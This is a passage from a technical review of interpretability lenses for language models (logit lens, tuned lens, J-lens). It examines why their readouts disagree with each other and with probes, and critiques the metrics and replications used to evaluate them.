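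Newer models still show the problem. On prompts with a protein sequence and a face drawn in text characters, Gurnee and colleagues found that the logit lens was mostly noise at all the blocks they compared in Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the J-lens gave a coherent series of intermediate concepts. Yan and colleagues give the usual explanation, that earlier representations have not yet rotated into the output's coordinates. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, gives the same explanation for transformers he trained to have easily interpreted units. He reports that the output of a unit in the middle of the network is illegible through the raw unembedding, and that a tuned lens reveals the computation several blocks earlier. The tuned lens result is weaker evidence of rotation than it looks, because a tuned lens can also produce an answer that the model has not yet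 computed.

A correction can also make readouts worse, as in the second row of the table. *LatentLens* (2026) compares lenses on language models that accept images, at the positions that hold pieces of the picture. The tuned lens was 1.8 percentage points better than the logit lens on one pairing of language model and image encoder, and worse on the other three. On the pairing of OLMo with the encoder CLIP, it made early blocks more interpretable, but at blocks 24 to 31 interpretability fell by 31 to 44 points. Training had started from the identity and penalised large weights, which should have prevented this. One possible reason is that the lens is trained to match the model's output, which at an image position needn't describe that part of the image. The training set was also small, with about 1.15 million visual tokens compared with about 65 million text tokens in the original recipe.

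*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports mixed results for the tuned lens on text. Researchers add a steering vector to the hidden state to push the output in a chosen direction, and the paper uses lenses to choose the block at which to add it. On geography questions, the tuned lens raised the readout score at block 22 of a Gemma model from 0.260 to 0.698. At the last block of a Qwen model it raised the score from 0.002 to 0.576, although drift probably doesn't explain that gain, since the logit lens at the last block should be the model's own output step. The logit lens was better for choosing the block, however. On Gemma-2-2B it found the best block, or nearly, in four of five task families, while the tuned lens did so only for geography. On analogies, the tuned lens picked a block three too early, where steering had 8% of its best effect. The paper's explanation is that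 the logit lens measures what steering acts on.

### Rescaling and outliers

The readout can also change even when the coordinates keep their meaning. The final normalisation rescales the whole state, so growth in one part shrinks the normalised values of the rest.

We can add a third coordinate to the state in the example, with zero weight in the logits of both A and B. After dividing by the root mean square, A's logit at (3, 1, 0) is 1.10 higher than B's, which gives A a probability of 75%. At (3, 1, 30), the difference is only 0.11 and the probability is 53%. The coordinates for A and B haven't changed, but the lens seems to show the model losing confidence.

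Dividing every score by the same positive number can't change the order of the tokens. Belrose and colleagues make a similar point in a footnote on reading model weights, where they omit the normalisation if the vector or the unembedding is centred. But many models use LayerNorm, which also adds a learned offset. If that offset adds 0.5 to token B's score, A leads by 0.60 in the first state and trails by 0.39 in the second, so the top token changes too.

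Real models can have coordinates far more than ten times larger than their neighbours. *Which the Eye Fears* (2026) describes "massive activations", a few coordinates that exceed the normal range by orders of magnitude, and says they persist because blocks hardly read them. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points to the normalisation before each block, which makes the block depend far more on the state's direction than on its size, so one coordinate can grow very large with little effect. But growth in a single coordinate also changes the direction, and is harmless only if later blocks have learned to discount it, so the second explanation depends on the first.

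The model never applies the unembedding in the middle of the network, so the unembedding may not have learned to give the outlier there little weight. Suppose token B gives the third coordinate a weight of 0.1. At (3, 1, 30), B then scores 1 + 3 = 4 and beats A. If a late block removes the outlier, the model still outputs A. If the outlier is 30 on every text, it holds no information about the text.

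Outliers appear and disappear at different depths. In LLaMA, GPT-2 and Qwen models, *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that they first appear in the MLP of the first block and then travel along the residual stream, while the final blocks produce new ones. A logit lens applied halfway through the model passes the early outliers to the unembedding, which normally receives the late ones.

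Separating the part of the state that the model decodes doesn't solve this. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tests small models with an extra channel reserved for decoding, and the outlier reappeared there, on the same coordinate as in the working channel and mostly at the start token. In ordinary versions of these models, one fixed coordinate was the largest outlier in 54% of blocks at 160 million parameters and in 92% at 290 million. (Size may not be the reason, as the larger model also predicted text less well.)

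A fitted map can learn to compensate for an outlier, but then it depends on the outlier being present. Belrose and colleagues moved maps between blocks of Pythia 12B and found that the loss was greater when a map went from a block with outliers to one without than when it went the other way.

### Words that a lens favours

Another cause is a constant bias toward certain tokens. Suppose the later blocks add (4, 0) to every state. A state of (1, 3) ends as (5, 3), so the model outputs A, but the logit lens reads B. The logit lens makes the same four-point error on every text, and the tuned lens's constant term corrects this kind of error.

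The logit lens's average gap of 4 to 5 bits in GPT-Neo-2.7B is a bias of this kind. Belrose and colleagues use a betting argument to explain why it matters. A rational forecaster's beliefs shouldn't move in a direction an observer can predict, since the observer could profit by betting on the move. Anyone who knows which tokens the logit lens underrates could bet on those tokens and win on average. Part of the movement in a series of logit-lens readouts is only this bias shrinking, so the series is not a record of a belief responding to evidence.

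The tuned lens removes most of this bias, but it also has a default. If a hidden state contained no information the lens could use, the loss would be lowest when the lens returned the average of the model's output distributions, in which frequent words like "the" are the most probable. So a frequent word in an early readout could be an early prediction by the model or the lens's default. The default is especially worth suspecting in early blocks, where the constant term made up nearly all of the lens's correction in Gurnee and colleagues' model.

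The logit lens can also favour the input token, as it does in BLOOM and OPT-125M. In BLOOM 560M, Belrose and colleagues show that it gives the current token very high probability at many blocks. The state may still contain the vector the model started from, which is a simpler explanation than the model expecting each word to repeat until late in the network. This vector is especially easy to mistake for a prediction in models with tied weights, which use one matrix both to turn tokens into vectors and to score them at the end.

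Weight tying seems to make early states harder to decode even with a fitted lens. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) trained tuned lenses on three pairs of models and found a larger KL divergence in the early blocks of the tied model each time. The two OLMo-1B models give the cleanest comparison, since Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B also differ in size, and GPT-Neo-2.7B and Pythia-2.8B differ somewhat in architecture. GPT-Neo, the tied model in the last pair, is also one of the models on which the logit lens first failed.

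### Close contests and split words

Any of these effects can flip a near-tie. A token with probability 0.41 leads a rival at 0.39 by only 0.05 in score, and a slight drift or a change of map could easily reverse that lead. It therefore helps to report this margin with every flip.

Words that span several tokens, like "blackmail", can also make a readout misleading. Gurnee and colleagues tested 126 prompts whose unstated middle step was one to four tokens long. The J-lens did well when that step was a single token but much worse as the number of tokens grew, and averaging its scores over all of a word's tokens didn't help. A drop in rank may therefore mean only that the model has switched to a word with more tokens for the same thing.

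To check whether a name appears in a readout, Ni and Zou find the rank of the first token of each content word in the name, skipping words like "University", and keep the best rank. They also discard any token shared by two of the entities they want to tell apart, because a shared token can't show which of them the state contains.

When a model writes in a non-Latin script, a readout can change its spelling while the word stays the same. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) had Llama-2-13B convert the Malayalam word for "tiger" into Devanagari, the script of Hindi. Between blocks 20 and 40, the logit lens showed "ka", "adu" and "va", the sounds of the word in Latin letters, before the Devanagari characters appeared. A general bias toward Latin tokens wouldn't explain why these fragments spell the right word. The researchers used the older Llama-2 for this example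 because Llama-3 splits Devanagari characters into bytes, which makes the readout illegible. Averaged over 130 samples, Latin fragments also appeared in the upper blocks of Llama-3.1-8B for all five target scripts.

Whether the content changed here depends on whether script counts as content. The word is the same throughout, but its script may not be settled until late. Gurgurov and colleagues switched the script of a model's output by adding a vector to the hidden states, and the meaning largely survived. So the model can vary script separately from meaning, and the move from "ka" to a Devanagari character may be a real change in script without a change in meaning.

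### Changes that a lens misses

The content can also change while the readout stays the same. If a change δ in the state raises every token's score by the same amount, the softmax cancels it. In the example with three coordinates, where neither token's score depends on the third, going from (3, 1, 0) to (3, 1, 2) leaves A on top, though later blocks may use the third coordinate for something important. Real vocabularies are much larger than the hidden state, and the J-lens directions usually span all of it, so few changes leave the full readout exactly the same. But many don't affect the top ten tokens, and most people look only at those.

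Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens with probes for four properties of a text: programming language, verb tense, part of speech and capitalisation. A sentence in the past tense raised the tense probe's score by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking. When they told the model to imagine that some JavaScript was Python, "python" rose in the J-lens by several standard deviations, but the Python probe's score hardly changed. They had first removed the strongest J-lens directions from the probe, which made it largely insensitive to the kind of change the J-lens detects, so this second result is less surprising than it sounds. Still, it would be wrong to conclude from the appearance of "python" that the model had begun to encode the code itself as Python.

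Whether a property appears in a readout can depend on the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a passage in British spelling and asked it either to predict the next word or to name the dialect. The dialect's name appeared in the J-lens at several positions when the model had to name it, but at few or none when it had to continue the text. Yet the model continued with "colour", so it was using the dialect in both cases. The dialect may still have affected the readout during continuation by raising words like "colour" instead of its own name.

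Some concepts do not decode to a word through most of the network. In Oskin's models, most units in the feed-forward layers respond selectively to some feature of the text, but their outputs decode to a recognisable category of words only about half of the time. Abstract concepts in particular become readable as tokens only in the final blocks. Oskin built these models from unusual components, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. But where a concept becomes readable only late, its name can appear suddenly in a readout even though the model detected the concept many blocks earlier.

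## Where in the network do lenses disagree?

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues measured how closely the logit lens, the tuned lens and the J-lens agree at 25 depths of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper's block numbers are percentages of depth. The 25 points are evenly spaced from 0 to 100, about 4.2 apart, and rounding gives points at 33, 38, 58, 62 and 92, where the paper draws its boundaries. On the prompt with the steps "Mars" and "red", the logit lens therefore gives fragments below 58% of the network's depth ("block 58" in the paper). In a model with 34 blocks, such as Gemma-3-4B, that would be about block 20.

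### Four ranges of depth

Two of the measures compare readouts: the symmetric KL divergence and top-1 agreement, both averaged over held-out text similar to pretraining data. A third compares the lenses themselves. Leaving the normalisation aside, a lens gives token v the score

w_v · (T_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ) = (T_ℓᵀ w_v) · h_ℓ + w_v · b_ℓ

where w_v is the token's row of W_U. The vector T_ℓᵀ w_v is the lens vector for v, the direction in the hidden state that raises v's score. For the logit lens it is simply w_v. The third measure is the cosine between two lenses' vectors for the same token, averaged over the vocabulary.

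| Depth (%) | Points measured | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| 0–33 | 9 | No pair of lenses agrees on readouts. The logit and tuned lens vectors have a cosine of about 0.9; the J-lens vectors are nearly orthogonal to both. |
| 38–58 | 6 | The cosine between J-lens and logit lens climbs from near 0 to about 0.7, but their KL stays near its peak and top-1 agreement stays low. |
| 62–92 | 8 | The J-lens and logit lens readouts converge. The tuned lens still differs from both. |
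| 96–100 | 2 | All three lenses converge on every measure. |

Gurnee and colleagues attribute the J-lens's near-zero cosines in the first third of the network to low rank, meaning that its vectors for all tokens lie in a small subspace of the hidden state. This limits how large the cosines can be. If the subspace has r of the d dimensions and no special relation to the unembedding, a typical unembedding row w_v has only a fraction √(r/d) of its length inside it. With 40 dimensions out of 4,000, few J-lens vectors could have a cosine much above 0.1 with the logit lens vector for the same token. Averaging may just have cancelled most of the effects, and the J-lens readouts at these depths are also noisy, so the low cosines don't show that the J-lens has found where the model really stores each word there.

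### How can vectors align while readouts differ?

In the first third of the network, the logit and tuned lenses have similar vectors but almost never the same top word. The top words differ because of the term w_v · b_ℓ, which the cosine similarity leaves out.

In the earlier example, the logit lens scores token A at 3 and token B at 1 for the two-coordinate state (3, 1). A tuned lens whose matrix is the identity and whose b_ℓ is (0, 4) scores them at 3 and 5, so it outputs B. The two lenses have identical vectors, with a cosine of 1, but the KL divergence between their readouts is 1.52 nats. Setting b_ℓ to zero removes the divergence because it turns the tuned lens into the logit lens.

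Gurnee and colleagues also removed b_ℓ from the real lens, and the KL divergence between the tuned and logit lenses fell to near zero throughout the first third of the layers. So training had left the tuned lens's matrix close to the identity in those layers.

The measurement shows that the tuned lens's *correction* ignores its input at these depths, not that the whole lens does, as they conclude. The readout still contains h_ℓ, and a strong enough state can outweigh the constant correction. In the toy example, (9, 1) becomes (9, 5), and the lens still outputs A. The near-zero top-1 agreement suggests that the constant usually decides the top word in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Comparing the full readout with b_ℓ decoded on its own would settle the matter. If the two matched on every text, the lens would be ignoring its input.

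A cosine of 0.9 is also less close than it sounds, since it corresponds to an angle of 26 degrees. Yet the readouts nearly matched once the constant was removed, possibly because the matrices differ mainly along directions that real hidden states rarely take. Such differences would lower the cosine, which counts every direction equally, but would barely change a readout, which depends only on the directions present in h_ℓ.

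Between 38% and 58%, the J-lens and the logit lens still disagree even as their vectors move closer together. The J-lens has no b_ℓ, so the constant can't be the cause this time. But a cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees, which leaves plenty of room for different readouts. Suppose the hidden state has a third coordinate, and the vectors are:

| Lens | Vector for A | Vector for B | Scores at (3, 1, 0) | Scores at (3, 1, 4) |
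|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | A 3, B 1 | A 3, B 1 |
| J-lens | (1, 0, −1) | (0, 1, 1) | A 3, B 1 | A −1, B 5 |

The cosine is 0.71 for both tokens. The lenses agree when the third coordinate is zero and disagree when it is 4. If the later blocks turn the third coordinate into B on this text, the J-lens detects a concept that the logit lens misses. If they do so on most texts but not on this one, the J-lens is wrong. Neither the cosine nor the KL divergence can distinguish these cases.

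### "Mars" and "red" by depth

On the Mars prompt, the three lenses disagree most between 38% and 58% of the network's depth, where their top readouts include "color", a word fragment and "red". In later layers, only the tuned lens still differs from the others, because it never ranks "Mars" first.

The tuned lens's early "red" can't come from the bias alone, because the constant b_ℓ is the same for every prompt, and on other prompts the lens gave whitespace or the next letter of a protein sequence. The hidden state at 38% must contain something that leads to "red", though not necessarily the finished answer.

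Comparing only the top words exaggerates this disagreement. Gurnee and colleagues note that "Mars" appears in the tuned lens's readout at some depths, but lower in the list. The same is true of "big" and "nine", the middle steps of two other prompts.

The size of the gap also varies by prompt. On a multilingual prompt, the J-lens found "Chinese" only one measuring point before the logit lens did, or about 4% of the network's depth. Gurnee and colleagues chose their six prompts to illustrate how the logit and tuned lenses fail, so these examples don't show how often those lenses fail. The averages over held-out text don't show this either, since most positions in ordinary text don't require an unstated middle step.

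### Do the same ranges appear in other models?

*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) compared the logit lens and J-lens vectors for 203 words in Gemma-3-4B-it, which has 34 layers. The average cosine between a word's two vectors was 0.06 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 20, 0.51 at layer 27 and 0.79 at layer 33. Two random directions in this model's 2,560 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value.

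As in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the vectors in Gemma are nearly perpendicular in the first third of the network and converge near the top, but they converge later than in Sonnet. At layer 20, which is 59% of the way through Gemma, the cosine is 0.31, while in Sonnet it has reached about 0.7 by that depth. The two studies used different words and fitted their J-lenses on different text, so the real difference between the models may be smaller. Still, the 38% and 62% boundaries may not apply to other models.

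The depth at which a word becomes readable also depends on the word. Zahedi and colleagues found that the J-lens ranks a country's name first or second at the country's own token from layer 1 onward. The words in their antonym and translation prompts ranked only about 200th at their own tokens at layer 4, and those with more dictionary senses tended to rank worse. Their explanation is that averaging keeps a word's consistent effects, and a word with many senses has few of these until the context selects one sense, around layer 16.

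A third factor is whether depth is judged by a word's rank or by when it becomes the top word. In the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the J-lens ranks "Texas" highly at the token "Dallas" from layer 6, but "Dallas" remains the top word until layer 28. The same readouts place "Texas" at 18% of depth by rank and 82% by top word. When an answer was readable, it became readable with the J-lens only a layer or two earlier than with the logit lens. A comparison of depths between lenses has to use the same criterion for both, or the criterion could easily affect the result more than the lens does.

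### Comparing the logit lens with Patchscopes

Agreement studies can also compare one verdict per prompt instead of whole readouts. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens to find when a model settles on its answer while writing out its reasoning. They counted the model as committed at a step if the lens gave the correct answer's token a probability above 0.3.

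To check the logit lens, Li and colleagues compared it with Patchscopes on 8,864 reasoning steps from three models and seven benchmarks. The two methods agreed on 75.6% of steps at mid-depth and 74.7% at the final layer. On the other 24.4% of steps at mid-depth, only Patchscopes found the answer. The logit lens alone found it on 0.0% of steps at mid-depth and 1.5% at the final layer. Li and colleagues conclude that the logit lens is conservative, meaning that it sometimes misses an answer but almost never reports one that isn't there.

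Using the mid-depth figure this way is a problem because a lens that never found the answer would also have a logit-lens-only rate of 0.0%. The logit lens may have almost never found the answer at that depth, since in 12 of 14 configurations of Llama 3.1 8B, more than 80% of the rise in the answer's probability happened in the final 13% of the layers. There were therefore probably few cases where it could show an answer that Patchscopes missed.

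At the final layer, the logit lens is the model's own output step, so it can't misread the state's coordinates. If coordinate change caused most of the disagreement at mid-depth, the logit lens and Patchscopes should agree much more at the final layer, but agreement is about the same. It's more likely that they measure different things. The logit lens gives the next token, while Patchscopes may reveal other content in the state or add content of its own.

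In one of the paper's examples, Qwen2.5-14B wrote out an inequality showing that an expression is at least 16. The logit lens gave the answer a probability of 0.00 at that step and 1.00 at the next, where the model wrote that the minimum is 16. Li and colleagues suggest that the lens may capture commitment to the answer token rather than knowledge of the solution. Calling the logit lens conservative isn't quite right here, since the 0.00 may be a correct reading of the next token.

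### Could a tuned lens fitted on 30 examples disagree?

The same paper reports much higher agreement between the logit lens and a tuned lens. Li and colleagues fitted the tuned lens, an affine map for each layer, on 30 calibration instances. They then compared the two lenses' yes-or-no results for whether the model had reached the answer. Agreement was 99.2%, 99.4%, 99.8% and 100% in four combinations of model and benchmark. They take this as evidence that the logit lens's assumption of linearity introduces no systematic bias.

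How much a map fitted on so few instances could differ from the identity depends on how many hidden states each instance supplied and where training started. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, the map has about 16.8 million adjustable numbers per layer. Plain gradient descent changes the matrix by adding products g hᵀ, where h is a training state and g is a gradient, so n training states produce a total change of rank at most n. If each instance supplied one state and training began at the identity, the change would have rank at most 30, and the matrix would still act as the identity on at least 4,066 of the 4,096 dimensions.

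Using every token would remove this limit. Thirty traces of 1,000 tokens would supply 30,000 states, although Belrose and colleagues trained on roughly 2,000 times as many tokens. A fit that didn't start from the identity could also end up far from it, and the constant b_ℓ can change a readout considerably even when the matrix hardly changes. So a near-identity map is plausible with such a small sample, but not certain.

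The larger problem is the yes-or-no verdict, which counts two lenses as agreeing whenever both miss the answer. If each lens found the answer on 0.4% of steps, and never on the same step, they would still agree on 99.2% of steps. Measuring agreement only on the steps where at least one lens found the answer would be more informative.

Agreement between language models can be inflated in a similar way. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared how strongly Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o favoured "true" over "false" on a set of questions. One model's scores explained 66% of the variance in the other's across all the questions, but only 42% and 35% within the two groups formed by splitting the questions by correct answer. Much of the overall agreement came from both models separating the true cases from the false ones.

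This result also conflicts with the comparison in Claude Sonnet 4.5, where a tuned lens differed from the logit lens up to 92% of the model's depth. Both results can be right, since the models and measures differ. But a tuned lens that agrees with the logit lens almost everywhere might not have learned the corrections that should distinguish it from the logit lens.

### Does one-way disagreement show which lens is better?

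Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, propose interpreting disagreements by their direction. They tested Minerva-7B, an Italian model with 32 layers, on 125 prompts containing a falsehood, such as a question about the population of "London, capital of France". The model gave a wrong answer on 29 of the prompts that their method could assess. For each of these, they checked whether a lens ranked the true name among its top ten tokens.

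| Depth (%) | J-lens finds it | Logit lens finds it | J-lens only | Logit lens only | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–35 | 14 | 12 | 6 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 35–61 | 23 | 20 | 4 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 61–94 | 25 | 21 | 4 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 94–100 | 17 | 15 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 |

The paper gives only the total number of disagreements for the 35–61% and 94–100% ranges, but the split can be worked out from the other columns. The p-values come from an exact McNemar test, which ignores the prompts where the lenses agree and treats each of the others as a coin toss. Davide and Collovà read the two-way disagreement in the earliest range as noise and the one-way disagreement between 61% and 94% as an advantage for the J-lens. They acknowledge that 4 against 0 isn't statistically significant.

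The data also don't establish a difference between the two ranges. If the J-lens won 60% of disagreements at every depth, as it did in the earliest range, it would still have a 13% chance of winning four out of four. Even when tested against a 50% win rate, a unanimous split needs at least six prompts to bring p below 0.05.

The top-ten cut-off exaggerates the gap between the lenses, much as the top-100 cut-off did in Ni and Zou's study, and a larger sample wouldn't fix this. The four true names that only the J-lens found ranked 8th or 9th in its readouts and 17th to 21st in the logit lens's. With a cut-off of 25, which Davide and Collovà also tried for the J-lens, the logit lens would have found all four, and the one-way disagreement would be gone.

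The paper also doesn't give false-positive counts for either lens, only for a linear probe, which wrongly flagged 5 of 20 control prompts in this depth range. These counts matter because a lens that moved every plausible name up the list would produce one-way disagreement without reading the state any better. A suitable control would be an equally plausible name unrelated to the question, like the control entity in Ni and Zou's study.

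In both this study and Li and colleagues', another method finds all or nearly all of what the logit lens finds, and more. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the logit lens is careful, while Davide and Collovà take it as a sign that the logit lens misses things. Both could be true, but knowing which method finds more isn't enough to establish either without also knowing whether the extra findings are correct.

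### Two-way disagreement may contain information

It's also too quick to dismiss two-way disagreement as noise. An earlier line of work shows why, although it compared probes with model outputs instead of one lens with another. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, trained linear probes to judge whether an answer was correct from the final-layer hidden states of GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They then compared the probes with the probabilities that the models themselves gave to the answers, and distinguished three kinds of disagreement in which a probe can do better:

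- **Model confabulation:** the model is confident and wrong, while the probe is uncertain.
- **"Deception":** the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. Liu and colleagues kept this name from earlier work but make no claim about intent.
- **Heterogeneity:** the probe and the model are each more accurate on different questions.

On two of three datasets, the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse, and confident contradictions were rare. Only CREAK, a set of true and false factual claims, had many "deception" cases, and it also had many probe errors. So a mismatch between a probe and an output usually wasn't a sign that the model confidently represented one answer and gave another.

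A weighted average of the probe and the model beat the probe alone in four of six tests. For GPT-J on science exam questions, accuracy was 84.1% for the model, 88.6% for the probe and 90.5% for the average. This gain doesn't prove that the two methods suited different questions, because averaging two noisy measurements also tends to improve accuracy.

Refitting the J-lens on new text could help separate these explanations for the Minerva prompts. If the same six prompts fell on one side and the same four on the other after several refits, sampling noise in the J-lens would be a poor explanation, and it would be worth looking for what the prompts on each side have in common.

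Unlike top-1 agreement, Liu and colleagues' categories also account for confidence. A nearly flat readout is hardly evidence against a confident one, even if their top words differ.

### Why agreement is weak confirmation

Agreement between two lenses is weaker evidence for a readout if both lenses can make the same mistake. Suppose each lens outputs "Mars" in 80% of cases where the state contains it and in 10% of cases where it doesn't. A "Mars" readout from one lens is then 8 times as likely when the state contains "Mars" as when it doesn't. If the lenses' errors are independent, the ratio for two matching readouts is 64. If half of each lens's false readouts come from a fault that affects both, the ratio drops to about 12. If the lenses always make the same errors, the ratio stays at 8 and the second readout adds no evidence.

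The vocabulary lenses all use W_U and the final normalisation, including any learned offset, so they share several possible sources of error. The J-lens also becomes more like the logit lens near the output, as J_ℓ approaches the identity.

The lenses therefore agree most often in the last few percent of the network, where agreement is least informative. Agreement between the J-lens and the logit lens would be more informative at around 40% of depth, where their vectors still point in very different directions, but they rarely agree there. The shared "Mars" in the upper part of the network falls between these two cases. It is evidence against the J-lens's map having created the word, since the logit lens gives it without that map, but it doesn't rule out an error from W_U or the normalisation.

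Patchscopes still relies on some of these shared parts, because the model that describes the state uses an unembedding to produce its words. A probe uses none of them, so agreement between a lens and a probe is harder to explain by a fault in the unembedding. A probe can also disagree with the model's output at the final layer, where all the vocabulary lenses agree. In Liu and colleagues' study, GPT-J was right on 50.4% of the CREAK claims and a final-layer probe on 71.0%, so they must have disagreed on at least a fifth of them. The two methods didn't use exactly the same vector, because the probe read the state after the answer had been added to the question. A probe also learns from labels, so it can pick up a property that the model represents but doesn't use.

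## Which scores show that a lens reads correctly?

To find out which lens is right, researchers need to compare the readouts with something they already know, because comparing lenses with one another can't show this. They have used two references, the model's own next-token output and an intermediate concept that the model should need for its answer. The main lenses rank in opposite orders depending on which reference is used.

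### Two yardsticks, opposite winners

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues scored the logit lens, the tuned lens and the J-lens both ways. They first compared each readout with the model's next-token distribution, using KL divergence, top-1 accuracy and entropy. The tuned lens came closest at every depth, as expected from its training. The J-lens did worst, with a higher KL divergence than even the uncorrected logit lens through most of the network.

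The second measure uses six sets of prompts: multihop, association, multilingual, order of operations, poetry and typo. Each prompt has a known intermediate, a single-token word that appears neither in the prompt nor as the predicted output. Each lens was checked for that word at one chosen token position per prompt. The J-lens scored highest on all six sets, narrowly ahead of the logit lens on multihop and association and far ahead on the other four. The tuned lens came last and found almost nothing on association and poetry. In those two sets the readout position is a full stop or a line break, where predicting the next token has little to do with the intermediate word.

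These results are compatible, because a readout can't rank both the output and the intermediate first. So at any one block, the share of test prompts where a lens ranks the output first plus the share where it ranks the intermediate first is at most 1. A lens that reproduced the output perfectly would never rank the intermediate first.

The J-lens has poor next-token agreement, which Gurnee and colleagues call "a feature rather than a defect". Poor agreement doesn't prove a defect, but a lens that returned random words would also agree poorly, so the case for the J-lens has to come from the second yardstick.

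### What the recovery score rewards

An intermediate counts as recovered at k if it is among the top k tokens of the readout at any block. Pass@k is the fraction of intermediates recovered at k. To get a single number, Gurnee and colleagues plot pass@k against log k, take the area under the curve (AUC), and scale it so a lens that always ranks the intermediate first scores 1.

The effect of the logarithm is easiest to see with one intermediate. Let r be its best rank at any block. The curve is 0 for cut-offs below r and 1 from r onward, so if the cut-offs run from 1 to K, the area is

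1 − log r / log K

or zero if r is larger than K. The lens's score is the average of these areas. With K = 1,000, a best rank of 1 earns 1, a rank of 10 earns 0.67 and a rank of 100 earns 0.33. Moving a word from rank 200 to rank 100 gains as much as moving it from rank 2 to rank 1, though only the second change would matter to someone reading the top of the list. A score of 0.5 can mean that the lens ranks half the words first and misses the rest, or that it ranks every word about 32nd.

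The score uses the best rank at any block, so it also doesn't show where in the network a lens works. If an intermediate stays in the hidden state until late blocks, where the logit lens reads well, the logit lens gets full credit and the J-lens gets nothing extra for finding the word earlier. In this respect, the score probably understates the J-lens's practical advantage.

### How often would a lens hit the word by accident?

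Searching many blocks also gives a lens many chances to find the word by luck. Suppose the lens ranks a vocabulary of V tokens at random. A given word lands in the top k at one block with probability k/V. The probability that it does so in at least one of L independent blocks is

1 − (1 − k/V)^L

which for small k is about L times the probability at one block. For 250,000 tokens and 23 blocks:

| Cut-off k | One block | Any of 23 blocks |
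|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.004% | 0.09% |
| 100 | 0.04% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 4% | 61% |

So random ranking matters little at small cut-offs. With K = 1,000, it would earn an AUC of only about 0.01.

But lenses rank common words and words related to the topic higher than chance would. Suppose that on prompts about Mars, the wrong but plausible word "Venus" has a 5% chance of reaching the top ten at any one block. If the 23 blocks were independent, "Venus" would reach it at one or more blocks on 69% of prompts. Neighbouring blocks share most of their hidden state, so the true figure would be lower. If the 23 blocks were equivalent to only five independent ones, the figure would be 23%, still more than four times the rate at one block.

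All the lenses get the same number of blocks, so the rule doesn't automatically favour one of them. But a lens whose readouts change from block to block gives more different guesses than one that repeats the same forecast, as the tuned lens tends to do. This could explain some of the J-lens's lead over the tuned lens.

Researchers can measure the effect with a matched control word. They take an equally plausible intermediate from another prompt and search for it in the same readouts, by the same rule. If "Mars" turns up on 70% of the Mars prompts and "Venus" on 60% of the same prompts, the lens is picking up little more than the topic. Ni and Zou's study used a control entity for this purpose.

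Petrowitsch and colleagues searched fine-tuned models for hidden behaviours. For each model, they trained a control on the same prompts but with normal answers. Two of their results had looked like detections until they compared them with the controls. Which lens scores better can also depend on how the blocks are combined. When they decoded weight changes, the J-lens gave a better median rank across blocks than the logit lens in 10 of 12 settings, but it rarely gave a better rank over all blocks combined, because it raised the same unrelated tokens at many blocks.

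Small leads are also uncertain because the prompt sets are small. The multihop set has 50 intermediates, so a pass rate of 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The error in the difference between two lenses can be smaller, since both read the same prompts. The template lens, which Gurnee and colleagues built for longer words, did modestly better than the J-lens at finding these 50 intermediates, but slightly worse on single-token intermediates in a second, similar set of prompts. The J-lens's narrow lead over the logit lens on multihop could likewise depend on the choice of prompts.

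### The failed replication on GPT-2

A self-described beginner tried to replicate the J-lens on GPT-2 and concluded in a LessWrong post that it doesn't work on that model. The implementation passed two checks. With the identity matrix as its map, it gave exactly the same readouts as the logit lens, and its derivatives matched a numerical estimate to within about one part in a million. A mistake in the derivatives is therefore unlikely to explain the negative result.

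The first metric was the rank each lens gave the model's own top next token on 60 held-out prompts. In GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 blocks. Its median rank was in the thousands at early blocks and about 5 to 38 at the last two, while the logit lens's stayed between 1 and 43. In GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters), the post counts one win for the J-lens in 23 blocks, but the ranks it gives for that block are 221 for the J-lens and 220 for the logit lens, which would be a narrow loss.

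The author fitted the lens on 30 sequences, then refitted it on 150 and got essentially the same result. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000, but their J-lens beat both other lenses at recovering intermediates even when fitted on as few as 10, so the small corpus is a weak explanation for the J-lens's losses here. Leaving out the first positions of each sequence during fitting mattered much more. Leaving out 16 improved the average rank at early blocks from 8,320 to 1,937, and leaving out 32 improved it to 408. The J-lens still lost at every block, but the size of the loss depends heavily on the fit.

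The first metric, next-token agreement, can't refute the main claim for the J-lens, because the J-lens's own paper reports that it came last on that metric. GPT-2 is also the model on which the logit lens first succeeded, so a correction had less to improve.

The second metric, which scores tokens one to five positions ahead, is closer to the claim because the J-lens averages effects on later positions as well as the current one. At block 9 of GPT-2 small, the J-lens trailed by about 8 to 9 nats at every distance. In GPT-2 medium, it trailed by 5.0 nats at one position ahead, 6.8 at two and 7.2 to 7.3 at three to five. All five gaps are smaller in the larger model, but they differ more between near and distant tokens. The post nevertheless takes the results as a sign that the gap grows with model size.

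If these scores are log probabilities, as the unit suggests, a gap of 8 nats means that the J-lens gave the correct token about 3,000 times less probability than the logit lens did. A lens that spread its probability evenly over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would have a loss of ln 50,257, or 10.8 nats. The logit lens's loss was probably above 3 nats, since the word was several positions ahead, so the J-lens probably did worse than this uniform guess by putting high probability on the wrong words. The metric therefore mixes two faults, poor ranking and misplaced confidence. Measuring the ranks of the correct future tokens would separate them.

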